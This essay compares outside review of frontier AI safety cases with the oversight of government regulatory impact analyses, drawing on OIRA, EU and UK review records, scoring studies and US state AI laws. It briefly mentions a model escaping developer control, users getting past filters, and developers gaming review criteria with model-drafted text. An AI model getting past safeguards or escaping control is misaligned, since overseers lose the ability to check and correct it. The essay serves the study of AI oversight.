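# What independent review of AI safety cases can learn from the oversight of regulatory impact analysis

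## Safety cases, impact analyses and the bodies that review them

In regulatory review, a central office checks the analysis that a government department writes to justify a new rule. A department that wants stricter limits on a pollutant, for example, must first describe the problem, the alternatives and what the rule would cost. Reviewers from outside the department then tell it whether the analysis is good enough. American presidents have run some version of this since the 1970s. Many European countries set up their reviewers later and made them more independent of ministers. The OECD's *Case Studies of RegWatchEurope regulatory oversight bodies* describes a surge in such arm's-length bodies over some twenty years, with examples from Norway to the Czech Republic.

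Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, now write similar documents about their own products. The documents argue that a model is safe enough to release or to use inside the company, and a few outside groups have started to check those arguments. Hardly any record exists yet of how well this checking works. Government review has decades of records, enough for researchers to score documents, count verdicts and measure delays. Whether its lessons apply to AI depends first on how similar the two fields' documents and reviewers are.

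### What the documents contain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The idea comes from industries where a failure can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of AI safety cases, lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) breaks the definition into argument, evidence, objective and scope. The objective is the most demanding part because the developer has to show that the outcome is acceptable. Following a design standard or running the best available tests is not enough.

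Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot and worries that it could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The claim might be that the chatbot, offered through the company's own website with its filters switched on, gives an amateur no meaningful help beyond what a search engine gives. The evidence might be a trial in which volunteers plan a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work, one group with the chatbot and another with only the internet, and the two groups score about the same. The argument connects the trial to the claim. It might be that the volunteers resemble the amateurs the company is worried about, the stand-in task is about as hard as the real one, and the volunteers knew how to get good answers out of the chatbot, so similar scores mean the chatbot gives no meaningful extra help.

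Any of those steps can fail. For example, the trial may have lasted two days when a real attacker would have months. A specific doubt that would undermine a step in the case if true is called a defeater. The case can be worthless even if the scores are accurate, so checking the numbers is only a small part of the review. Scope also matters, since this case covers the website but not a stolen copy of the model with the filters removed.

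A risk report is a developer's written assessment of the dangers of its models. It has no settled format, and may contain a safety case or resemble one. In a risk report on the same chatbot, the developer might discuss pathogens, cyberattacks and the chance of the model escaping the developer's control, give each a rough risk level, and admit that one is still worrying. A safety case can't end that way, because its author has set out to show that the system is safe enough.

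An impact analysis is the document in which a government body sets out the problem, options, costs and benefits of a proposed rule. Americans call it a regulatory impact analysis, and the British government and the European Commission call it an impact assessment. Clark (2025), in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, describes the American version. Jeffrey Clark was then acting head of the White House office that reviews these documents. An agency must identify the problem, say how serious it is, and consider alternatives, including taking no action. It must then measure costs and benefits against a baseline, a forecast of the world without the rule, and show how uncertain the figures are. The uncertainty analysis must be formal and quantitative if the rule's effects exceed $1 billion. Clark also warns analysts against assuming that a market failure exists,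 or that one intervention would correct it.

A small British case shows what a reviewer can add. In 2014 the government proposed that energy suppliers print a scannable code on household bills so that customers could easily read their consumption data. One option was to exempt small suppliers, and the department had given too little evidence that an exemption would defeat the purpose. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *15 years of Independent Scrutiny of Government Regulation* (2024), after the committee objected, the department calculated that small and micro businesses would bear 3.2% of the costs while holding 0.2% of the market. It could therefore exempt them and keep nearly all of the benefit. This is the committee's own account of a success it chose to publish, but it shows fairly clearly how a reviewer's request for a figure can change which option looks sensible.

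Companies that write AI safety cases are in much the same position as ministries that write regulatory impact analyses. Both want a particular conclusion. A ministry that has worked on a rule for two years wants the analysis to show that the benefits exceed the costs, and a company that has spent heavily on training a model wants to sell it. Both also know far more than their readers. The ministry has the industry data, and the company has the model, the test logs and any results it chose to leave out. Their readers have to make a decision and don't have time to redo the work.

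Safety cases differ from impact analyses in what they argue and who reads them. An impact analysis compares several courses of action, and the policy it accompanies may be good even if the analysis is poor. A safety case defends a single claim, so one unanswered defeater can invalidate it. A department's impact analysis goes to a cabinet, the White House or a college of commissioners, whose interests are wider than the department's. A company's safety case goes to its own executives, and US state laws on frontier AI do not require anyone above them to agree with it.

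### Three review bodies

Most of the evidence on regulatory review comes from three bodies. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews US federal rules and their impact analyses. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (RSB) sits inside the European Commission, the EU's executive, and reviews the Commission's impact analyses. The Commission publishes a description of the procedure. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) is the UK's independent reviewer and has published its rating criteria. The RSB column in the table below gives the rules under which the board built its record, before the Commission changed the board's powers in 2026. From here on, "opinion" means a review body's written judgment on an impact analysis.

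| | OIRA (US) | RSB (EU) | RPC (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers | The President picks the head and the Senate confirms; career staff do most of the reading | The Commission: a chair and four members from its own senior ranks, four experts from outside | Ministers; members have come from business, unions, consumer bodies and universities |
| What they see | The complete draft rule and its analysis, before publication | Every draft impact assessment, plus major evaluations of existing law | An early assessment of options, a final impact assessment, and later reviews of rules in force |
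| Verdicts | No grade; the review ends with or without changes, or the rule goes back or the agency withdraws it | Positive, positive with reservations, negative | Green (fit for purpose) or red (not fit for purpose) |
| Does a bad verdict stop the proposal? | Yes, unless more senior officials or the President settle the dispute the other way | A first negative does, until the department revises and resubmits; after a second, one vice-president may still take it to the commissioners | No; ministers can go ahead |
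| What the public gets, and when | A daily log of rules under review; on request, once the rule is out, the agency's original draft | The opinion and the impact assessment, once the Commission adopts the proposal | The opinion, normally once the department's own assessment is public |

OIRA has the most power of the three and is the closest to politics. Its procedure rests on Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, but the practice is older. *Managing Regulatory Review in the Biden Administration* traces it back to the New Deal and through the Nixon administration, which made agencies compare the costs and benefits of their alternatives. Richard Revesz was running OIRA when he gave this account in response to critics who regard the office as a Reagan-era device for blocking regulation.

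An agency first sends OIRA a list of planned actions and says which it considers significant. OIRA then decides which are, normally within ten business days. An action is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, conflict with another agency's plans, alter the budgetary impact of benefits or loans, or raise novel legal or policy issues. Only the economic criterion triggers the full impact analysis. President Biden raised the economic threshold to $200 million in 2023, but according to Clark it is $100 million again.

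The agency then submits the whole package to OIRA, which circulates it to other agencies and White House offices with an interest in the subject. Comments and revisions go back and forth for up to 90 calendar days, sometimes longer. The agency may not publish until OIRA has finished. Outsiders can ask for a meeting, at which officials listen but disclose nothing about the draft. OIRA then posts the meeting's date, subject and attendees. Disagreements that staff cannot settle go to more senior officials and, if necessary, to the President.

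OIRA's head can also return a rule to the agency with a public letter. The permitted grounds include inadequate analysis and conflict with the President's policies and priorities. An agency can therefore have a rule returned even when its impact analysis is excellent, and a rule may pass unchanged because its analysis was sound or only because the administration favored its aim. OIRA's record thus reflects both the quality of agencies' analyses and how well their rules fit the President's agenda.

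Executive Order 14215, of February 2025, extended OIRA review to regulators that Congress had set up to work at some distance from the White House (Federal Register, 2025). OIRA had not previously reviewed the rules of these agencies, which include the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Communications Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks. Clark gave the newly covered agencies four days from the date of his guidance to comply in full. The order's stated aim is presidential "supervision and control of the entire executive branch". It justifies this on the democratic ground that voters can hold a president to account but not a commissioner, and analytical quality plays little part in its reasoning.

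The RSB works more like an examining board. Its nine members serve full-time for three years and cannot serve a second term, so none of them has to worry about reappointment, although five are Commission officials who presumably expect to have a career there afterwards. They judge the analysis and leave the policy to the commissioners. In principle the Board reviews every impact assessment the Commission writes, and a proposal with an impact assessment needs a positive opinion, with or without reservations, to go forward on the ordinary track. A negative opinion mostly just delays a department. Even after a second one, the proposal can still go forward if a politician openly takes the decision to advance it. A department can publish an evaluation of existing law despite a negative opinion from the Board.

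The RPC began in 2009 as an advisory panel that commented on documents that were already public. It gained some power in 2011, when a cabinet sub-committee decided that new rules affecting business or civil society needed a fit-for-purpose rating from the RPC, and for a time it published a league table of departments. It later lost that gatekeeping role. In November 2024 it gave the impact assessment for the Employment Rights Bill a red rating, and ministers carried on with the bill.

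The grounds on which the RPC can fail a department have also changed. Under the framework that applied until September 2023, the committee could give a red rating for problems with the estimate of direct costs to business or the treatment of small firms. It now rates the rationale for acting, the range of options (which includes the treatment of small firms) and the justification for the preferred option. Failing on any of these makes the whole opinion red. The summary of a proposal's effects and the plan for monitoring it afterwards get only a quality label from "good" to "very weak", which does not affect the rating. A department can therefore pass with a poor analysis of costs if it satisfies the committee on the three rated areas.

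Since 2015 the committee has been able to send a department an Initial Review Notice, an informal warning that a red rating is coming, so that the department can revise the document and resubmit it. An analysis with a published green rating may therefore have been bad when first submitted. In 2018 the government exempted measures with a net effect on business of under £5 million a year from the committee's review. Departments themselves estimate whether their measures fall below that threshold.

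The three differ, but in each, the department that wrote the analysis does not choose who reviews it.

### Who checks AI developers' documents

At the time of writing, most outside review of AI safety cases and risk reports happens because a developer invites it. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports at Anthropic's invitation. The developer decides whom to ask, what to show them and when, and it can stop asking for reviews.

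The European Union goes some way towards a duty. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories write a report explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable, and submit it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. That explanation is close to a safety case. Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The evaluators test the model, but the AI Office, which is a regulator and not a third party, judges the written argument.

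American law on this subject comes from the states, and neither California nor New York has so far required outside review. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework must describe how the developer approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", and each new model's transparency report must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that barely used outside evaluators could presumably comply by saying so. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the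 bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the New York State Legislature lists as effective from 1 January 2027, has nearly the same clause. It requires the description to be "in detail", and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and $3 million for later ones, from a company that fails to follow its own framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the third-party clauses of both states as "a self-described policy commitment". That seems right, because a company can be penalised for breaking its commitment but decides for itself how much to commit to.

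Legislators in both states had considered going further by requiring outside audits. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required third-party audits of risk assessments and safeguards before release, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The New York bill as introduced would have required large developers to retain outside auditors, but an amendment removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

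Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that a developer that skips the audit faces the same scale of penalties as in New York.

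The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These are reasonable precautions for trade secrets, but they also give the company a good deal of control over the auditor's working conditions. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, which no department overseen by OIRA, the RSB or the RPC can do.

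Under the Senate text, the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor's report must describe material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets the task the same way, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes it as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". In the chatbot example, the auditor would check that the company ran the trial its framework called for, reviewed the results before release and published a summary. The audit clause does not require the auditor to judge whether two days of testing with volunteers supports a claim about determined attackers.

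An auditor might still have to consider whether the argument is sound, for either of two reasons. First, a developer's framework may say that it will release a model only if it has an adequate safety case, and the auditor would then have to form some view of what "adequate" means. That depends on the developer volunteering a standard that somebody could later hold against it, and a vague framework is easier to comply with. Second, the same section of the Illinois text bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because the audit covers the whole section, an auditor could fairly ask whether the published claims are true. But the ban excludes statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and many weak safety arguments would fit that description.

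A company also does not have to wait for the auditor before releasing a model. The audit happens once a year, regardless of what the company has released in the meantime, and a finding of non-compliance leads to publication and perhaps a civil penalty. The RSB can at least send a document back before the commissioners vote on the proposal, whereas an Illinois auditor may first read the file on a model after customers have been using it for months.

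## Scoring studies: does review improve the analysis?

OIRA has reviewed impact analyses since 1981, long enough for researchers to test whether its reviews improve them. One method is to grade the analyses and see whether those that got more attention from OIRA have higher grades. The most detailed grades come from the Regulatory Report Card, a project of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University.

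### How the Report Card works

Ellig and McLaughlin (2010), in *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, set out twelve criteria, each worth 0 to 5 points. Four concern whether an ordinary reader can find the analysis, understand it, and check its data and models. Four concern the analysis itself: the intended outcomes, the problem, the alternatives, and the costs and benefits. The other four concern use. Scorers look for signs that the agency used the analysis in its decision, and that it chose the option with the greatest net benefits or explained why not. They also check whether the agency set measurable goals and named the data that would later show whether the rule had worked.

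A 0 means the document has little or nothing on the subject. A 1 means it has a perfunctory statement, a 3 means reasonably thorough analysis of some aspects, and a 5 means complete analysis of nearly all aspects, with at least one practice other agencies could copy.

To score the criterion on the problem, scorers ask whether the agency names a market failure or other systemic problem, has a testable theory of why the problem is systemic, has credible evidence for that theory, and deals with uncertainty about the problem's existence and size. Suppose an agency wants airlines to include baggage fees in the first price they show, because passengers choose by the headline price and are surprised by the fees later. The agency names the failure clearly, so it gets a 4 on the first question. It explains why passengers overlook the fees but not why no airline wins customers by advertising full prices,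 so it gets a 3 on the second. It gets a 1 for evidence because it cites only one old survey, and a 0 for uncertainty because it never considers that it may have misjudged the size of the problem. The score for the criterion is the average, 2. A scorer can give these marks without having a view on whether passengers really do overlook the fees.

Two trained people score each analysis, then compare their marks and talk until they agree. The Regulatory Review's *A New Measure of the Quality of Regulatory Analysis* reports that the scorers were Mercatus scholars and economics professors from various universities, and that the project published notes justifying every score.

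The scorers disagreed fairly often before they discussed their marks. The Mercatus Center's *Appendix* on the reliability of the scores covers 111 analyses, or 1,332 pairs of marks. The two marks were identical in 39% of pairs, one point apart in another 39%, and at least three points apart in 7%. The center reports a kappa of 0.45, which it calls moderate agreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The center's table of paired marks gives 0.45 only if near misses are given partial credit, and about 0.26 if only identical marks count. Agreement was particularly low on whether the agency had chosen the option with the greatest net benefits or explained why not, with identical marks in only 27% of pairs.

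The 45 major rules that agencies proposed in 2008 averaged 27 points out of 60. Scores ranged from 7, for a Social Security rule on scheduling hearings, to 43, for a fuel economy standard for cars. Agencies did well at making documents easy to find and read, and worst at planning how to check a rule's results later.

### Longer reviews and higher scores

*Does OIRA Review Improve the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis?* (McLaughlin and Ellig, 2011) compared these grades with the number of days each rule spent at OIRA. Longer reviews were associated with higher grades. The paper then compared three kinds of rule for which McLaughlin and Ellig had reason to expect poorer analysis.

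| Rules proposed in 2008 | Number | Average score out of 60 | Average days at OIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer rules | 15 | 17.1 | 34.5 |
| Prescriptive rules | 30 | 32.4 | 66.1 |
| With a statutory deadline | 12 | 22.1 | 38.3 |
| Without a statutory deadline | 33 | 29.2 | 61.8 |
| Midnight rules | 7 | 24.9 | 62.1 |
| All other rules | 38 | 27.8 | 54.3 |

Transfer rules set how the government spends or collects money, for example what Medicare pays hospitals. Prescriptive rules require or forbid something. Transfer rules scored about 47% lower than prescriptive rules, and their reviews were about 48% shorter. Former OIRA officials told McLaughlin and Ellig that budget analysts do most of the reviewing of transfer rules and mainly check the effect on the federal budget. Agencies may plausibly have learned from this that nobody at OIRA will press them on the rest of the analysis. But the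 statute could also explain both the thin analysis and the short review. If Congress has already settled the main features of a payment formula, the agency has little reason to analyze alternatives and OIRA has little reason to read closely.

Rules with statutory deadlines also had weaker analysis and shorter reviews, but nine of those twelve rules were transfer rules. Among prescriptive rules, the three with deadlines scored slightly higher than those without, 34.7 against 32.2. With so few cases, it is impossible to tell whether the deadlines themselves did any harm.

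Midnight rules are those an outgoing administration hurries through in its last months. McLaughlin and Ellig counted a proposal as midnight if it left OIRA after June 1, 2008, the White House's own cutoff, and became final between the election and the inauguration. The six prescriptive midnight rules averaged 26.2 points, about 23% below the average of 34 for other prescriptive rules. Hurried review is an unlikely explanation for the low scores, because midnight rules spent no less time at OIRA than other rules did. The agencies had presumably rushed the analysis before OIRA saw it, and a review of ordinary length did not fix it. Six rules are a small sample, but the result is a warning against expecting review to fix a document written in a hurry.

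The number of days a rule spends at OIRA is a rough measure of how much review it gets. A rule may be there for a month and be read for only one day. OIRA also often gave agencies comments before the formal review began, so some long and technical rules have an official review time of a day or less.

Ellig and Fike (2013), in *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, tried to separate these influences. They dropped transfer rules and ran regressions on 71 prescriptive rules from 2008 to 2010, estimating how the score varied with each factor while holding the others fixed. In a revised journal version with the same title, Ellig and Fike (2016) used only the eight criteria on openness and analysis. The average rule scored 24 out of 40 points.

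In one of the 2016 models, a review of *t* days is associated with roughly 0.09*t* − 0.0004*t*² more points than a review of no days. That is about 2.3 points for a 30-day review, 4.0 for 60 days and 4.9 for 90 days. The curve peaks at around 110 days, after which longer reviews go with slightly lower scores. For comparison, the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how much they typically differ from the average, was 4.7 points. A simpler version of the model estimates an effect of similar size, but with much less certainty. In the 2013 version, lengthening an average review by 42 days went with a rise from 57% to 77% in the chance of an above-average score.

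Ellig and Fike also looked at OIRA's standing within the administration. Ten of the 71 rules cleared OIRA early in the Obama administration, while a career official was its acting head until the Senate confirmed the President's choice. Those rules scored about 2.7 points lower than otherwise similar ones. An acting head may well lose more arguments with departments, but much of the rest of the government was also changing leadership, and the data contain only one such period. The result also depends on the model. In the 2013 version, the drop was statistically clear for the criteria on use but not for those on openness or analysis.

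Agencies' actions before they wrote their proposals mattered about as much as OIRA did. Rules scored around 4 points higher when the agency had published an earlier notice asking for comments, and also when it had consulted state, local or tribal governments. They scored 4 to 5 points lower when it had held a public meeting beforehand. Ellig and Fike suspect that large interest groups use such meetings to make deals before anyone has done the analysis. In the 2013 version, an advisory committee more than halved the benefit associated with a longer OIRA review, perhaps because an agency can cite the committee when OIRA objects. That explanation is a guess, but an AI developer could easily use a panel of friendly experts in the same way.

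### Cause and effect

None of this proves that review improves analysis. A thorough document takes longer to read, so a good analysis may cause a long review. A difficult or contested rule may also lead the agency to do more work and OIRA to ask more questions. Ellig and Fike checked statistically for reverse causation in the agency's own steps, such as consulting states, but could not find the data to do the same for review time. They acknowledge that their regressions alone do not show that longer review causes better analysis.

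A stronger design would score both the first submission and the published version. The Report Card scores only the published version, so a high grade may mean that OIRA improved a poor draft or that the agency submitted a good one. Agencies must publicly identify the substantive changes they make to a rule during OIRA review, but they rarely post a marked-up copy of the analysis.

Ellig and Fike found one exception, a Food and Drug Administration proposal for graphic warnings on cigarette packs. The marked-up copy shows two substantial additions from the period of OIRA review, a table comparing the cost-effectiveness of different versions of the rule and an uncertainty analysis. In the analysis, the agency acknowledged that the benefits might be zero because its estimates of effectiveness were "in general not statistically distinguishable from zero". A federal appeals court later quoted those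 words when it struck the rule down. The additions match OIRA's guidance, but nobody can be sure that OIRA asked for them. If it did, the review worked very well, because it exposed a weakness that the agency had reason to leave vague.

The graders also had a stake in the subject. Ellig helped design the Report Card and is an author of both main studies that use it, and he and Fike argue for giving OIRA more staff and authority. The graders published their notes and data, so others can check their work. Still, the safest reading is that longer review is moderately associated with fuller analysis, and that review probably accounts for some of the difference.

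### Effects on the rules themselves

A better document does not necessarily lead to a better rule. When OIRA was considering its own scorecard, Harrington (2008), in *Comments on the Draft 2008 Report to Congress*, objected that OIRA's draft confused scoring an analysis with scoring the regulation it accompanies.

Economists who studied the regulations found little improvement. They usually measured cost-effectiveness, such as the cost per life saved. According to Ellig and Fike, Robert Hahn's *Reviving Regulatory Reform* (2000) found that rules did not become more cost-effective after OIRA was created. Scott Farrow's *Improving Regulatory Performance* found that White House review was associated with the rejection of some inefficient rules, but did not make the surviving rules more cost-effective or final rules more efficient than the proposals they came from. Ellig and Fike report that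 a 2006 paper by Farrow found that the cost per life saved had almost no influence on whether the government rejected a proposal.

These findings may be too harsh on OIRA because they depend partly on estimates, such as Farrow's data on the rules' economic impact. Suppose an agency claims that a rule will cost $100 million and save 50 lives, and OIRA makes it add $50 million of costs it had overlooked. The cost per life saved rises from $2 million to $3 million. The rule now looks worse than it did before review, but only because the estimate is more complete.

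Cost estimates often change between the proposed and final rule. An analysis published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared the two estimates for 160 rules finalized in 2012 and 2013. The estimate rose for 74 rules, fell for 46 and stayed the same for 40. The analysts could not tell whether the increases came from better accounting or from rules that had grown broader. Independent agencies issued 49 of the 160 rules, and OIRA did not then review those agencies' rules.

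A more troubling explanation for the weak effect on rules is that officials often decide first and analyze afterwards. For more than 40% of the 2008 rules, Ellig and McLaughlin found no evidence that the agency had used the analysis. They found documents indicating that it had influenced a significant decision for only about 20%. The analysis may have influenced more decisions than that, since economists can change a decision in conversation without leaving a written record. Ellig and Fike report a similar result for Europe from *The Many Uses of Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012), in which Claire Dunlop and colleagues examined 31 EU and UK analyses. Dunlop and colleagues judged that officials had used about half of them perfunctorily, and that only about 40% had improved anyone's understanding of what the rule would do.

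Many American impact analyses also remained incomplete after decades of White House review. Ellig and Fike cite several studies that assessed these analyses against a checklist, including one by Hahn and Patrick Dudley in 2007. Many of the analyses lacked basic elements such as a monetary value for the benefits or a meaningful alternative to the proposed rule.

### Complete is not the same as correct

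An analysis is complete if it covers everything it should, and correct if its claims are true. The Report Card mainly measures completeness and the quality of explanation. In the baggage example, an agency might predict savings of $300 million a year for passengers, document every source, give a careful range and compare five alternatives. Its analysis would score very well, and the score would not change if passengers then saved only $20 million.

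The two qualities are related. Scorers ask whether the evidence is credible, and an agency that has to list its assumptions may notice that one of them is unreasonable. But scorers work from the documents the agency published, so they have little chance of spotting a study that it left out. *Comments on Section E of Draft 2008 Report to Congress* similarly said that the measures in OIRA's planned scorecard were "reasonably objective" but could not determine the quality of an agency's answers.

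People with their own knowledge of the facts can catch errors of that kind. Ellig and Fike give an example from the Department of Energy, which published a preliminary analysis of efficiency standards for refrigerators before proposing any. Manufacturers pointed out that the department had left out the cost of repairing the extra components in efficient models. It had no repair data, so it collected some, partly from *Consumer Reports* and the retailer Best Buy. Commenters also doubted its method of inferring electricity use from household surveys, and the department obtained meter readings instead. A scorer using a checklist might have noticed the missing repair costs, but would have been less likely to know that the surveys were a poor guide to how much electricity refrigerators use.

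Agencies can also write their analyses to fit the scoring checklist. Ellig and McLaughlin took their criteria largely from the executive order and White House guidance that OIRA itself enforces, so an agency that spends three months satisfying OIRA will tend to do well on the Report Card, whether or not its estimates have become more accurate. In the 2013 version of their paper, Ellig and Fike worried that agencies might add analysis just to give an impression of quality and blunt OIRA's review. Their 2016 version defends the scoring on the grounds that it gives credit for clear writing and sound qualitative reasoning, so an agency can't earn full marks just by adding numbers. This is a fair defense against padding, but a weaker one against a well-written document that rests on a wrong assumption.

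The closest test of whether an analysis was correct is to compare its predicted costs and benefits with the actual ones after the rule has been in force for some years. A few researchers and OIRA's parent office have done this. Even then, the "actual" cost is measured against a world without the rule, which nobody can observe. Airlines, for example, might have started showing full prices without being required to. To learn how review affects accuracy, researchers would also have to compare the errors in heavily reviewed analyses with those in lightly reviewed ones. In 2011, McLaughlin and Ellig still regarded the link between good analysis and good results as untested. Agencies do little to prepare for later checks. The 71 rules that Ellig and Fike studied averaged 3.1 points out of 10 on the two criteria that cover this preparation.

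### Scoring a safety case

An outside reviewer could grade safety cases in much the same way. For the chatbot that might help someone make a pathogen, the reviewer could check whether the company defines its claim and the setting, documents its trial, reports uncertainty and answers the obvious defeaters. A low score would be a good reason to send the case back before an expert spends weeks on it.

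A high score would mean much less. Suppose a safety case gets 5 on eleven criteria and 0 on the twelfth, which is whether a two-day trial can support a claim about attackers who have months. Its total is 55 out of 60, well above the 48 that the best rule in Ellig and Fike's sample received, but the company still has no good reason to believe that the chatbot is safe. Adding up scores makes some sense for an impact analysis, where a strong section on costs is useful even if the section on alternatives is weak. A safety case can fail because of a single defeater, so the reviewer should report the score for each criterion instead of a total.

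The reviewer should also keep each scorer's marks from before discussion. The Mercatus scorers began nearly a point apart per criterion on average, while the benefit that Ellig and Fike associate with an average OIRA review is only about half a point per criterion. Differences of that size can be detected across 71 documents, but they are weak evidence about any single document. In a single safety case, large disagreements between scorers are more useful than the average score. If one expert gives the pathogen trial a 4 and another gives it a 1, one of them has probably seen a defeater that the other missed.

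If the reviewer scores both the first submission and the final version, it can later show what its comments changed, which OIRA mostly can't do. Higher scores on the final version will still be weak evidence of greater safety, because a developer that knows the criteria can have its own model draft a fluent paragraph for each one, producing a complete safety case with little effort. The reviewer needs to check correctness separately, such as by giving some of the volunteers two months with the chatbot or asking for test results that the developer left out.

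The company can also commit to predictions before release, such as how often users will get past the filters in the first three months. A reviewer could check these against the outcome much sooner than anyone can for most regulations. This works for common events, but a year without an attack would be only weak evidence that the chatbot gives attackers no meaningful help, because such attacks would be rare even if it did.

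## Opinion counts: how often reviewers say no

Several review bodies publish counts of their own verdicts. These counts cover many more documents than outside researchers have graded. Unlike the Report Card, they also include judgments of first submissions, before any revision in response to review. But the same bodies decide how strictly to apply the standard, so a change in the figures may come from a change in the documents or in how strictly reviewers judge them.

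### From first submission to final verdict

The British figures are the easiest to follow from first submission to final rating. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covers 122 assessments that the committee has reviewed since the government revised its rules in 2023. The committee rated 70% of them green at first submission and sent an Initial Review Notice, its informal warning, for another 28%. It rated the remaining 2% red without a warning because the department had already published the assessment. By the end, 95% were green and six assessments were red.

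The committee gives only percentages for the middle steps, so the whole numbers that follow are a reconstruction. Only 34 of 122 rounds to 28%, so 34 documents received warnings. Of the other 88, 85 or 86 passed at once and two or three failed without a warning. If those two or three stayed red, then three or four warned documents make up the rest of the six that ended red. But the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Corporate Report 1 April 2024*, which covers the year to March 2025, describes a Home Office analysis that failed without a warning and then passed after the department revised it. If the committee counts that document as green, up to five warned documents may have ended red. So 29 to 31 of the 34 warned documents, or 85% to 91%, later passed.

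The corporate report's own count is similar. That year, 23 submissions failed at first, and 20 of them (87%) passed after revision. Among impact analyses that had received a warning, 19 out of 20 passed.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (RSB) fails a larger share of first submissions, but it almost never fails the same document twice. The yearly figures come from its *Annual Report 2023* (2024).

| Year | Impact assessments reviewed | Negative first opinions | Share negative | Second negative opinions |
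|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 | 25 | 42% | 2 |
| 2017 | 53 | 23 | 43% | 1 |
| 2018 | 76 | 21 | 28% | 1 |
| 2019 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2020 | 41 | 19 | 46% | 1 |
| 2021 | 83 | 31 | 37% | 4 |
| 2022 | 70 | 24 | 34% | 0 |
| 2023 | 50 | 21 | 42% | 0 (some not yet resubmitted) |
| All years | 434 | 165 | 38% | 9 |

Over the eight years, reviewers issued about one second negative opinion for every 18 first negatives. By 2023, only 12% of first submissions got a positive opinion without reservations.

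Sweden's Better Regulation Council reviews impact analyses of proposals that affect businesses. It cannot make a ministry or agency resubmit a deficient analysis, though some agencies do so voluntarily. In the council's *Annual Report 2025*, 41% of 252 opinions were favorable. Because resubmission is not required, this figure is better compared with the pass rates for first submissions elsewhere than with Britain's final rate of 95%. About 70% of first submissions pass in Britain and about 60% in Brussels.

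### Strict reviewers or weak drafts?

The Swedish figure had fallen sharply. The council accepted 61% of analyses in both 2023 and 2024, and between 53% and 67% in the three years before that. But a new ordinance now requires authors to cover more subjects, including a proposal's effect on business revenue and how officials could later evaluate the results. The council also says it became stricter, and it now marks a required subject as deficient if the author leaves it out without explaining why it is irrelevant. Of the 16 subjects the council checks, authors did worst on revenue, with only 28% of descriptions acceptable.

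The breakdown by author helps to separate the new rules from a general decline in quality.

| Who wrote the analysis | Acceptable in 2023 | Acceptable in 2024 | Acceptable in 2025 | Opinions in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministries | 52% | 60% | 35% | 98 |
| Agencies, for their own regulations | 67% | 72% | 51% | 96 |
| Committees of inquiry | 56% | 32% | 33% | 51 |
| Agencies, in reports proposing legislation | 50% | 89% | 43% | 7 |

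Committees of inquiry are temporary bodies that study a question and often propose legislation. The old ordinance still applied to 46 of their 51 reports, so they can serve as a rough comparison group. Their results hardly changed in 2025, while those of ministries and agencies dropped by more than 20 points. If Swedish analysis had become worse in general that year, the committees' results should have dropped too, so the new rules and the stricter reading probably account for most of the fall. The comparison is imperfect, because the committees' rate had dropped by 24 points the year before, which the new ordinance can hardly explain. The council also issued 252 opinions in 2025, up from 185, and thinks the larger caseload contributed to the fall.

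The RSB's results for 2023 are weaker evidence of the same thing. The share of negative opinions rose from 34% to 42%, but with 50 documents that is a difference of about four opinions. The Board also scores each document on 13 components, such as the definition of the problem and the choice of options. The average score for first submissions hardly changed, and the averages within each type of opinion rose slightly.

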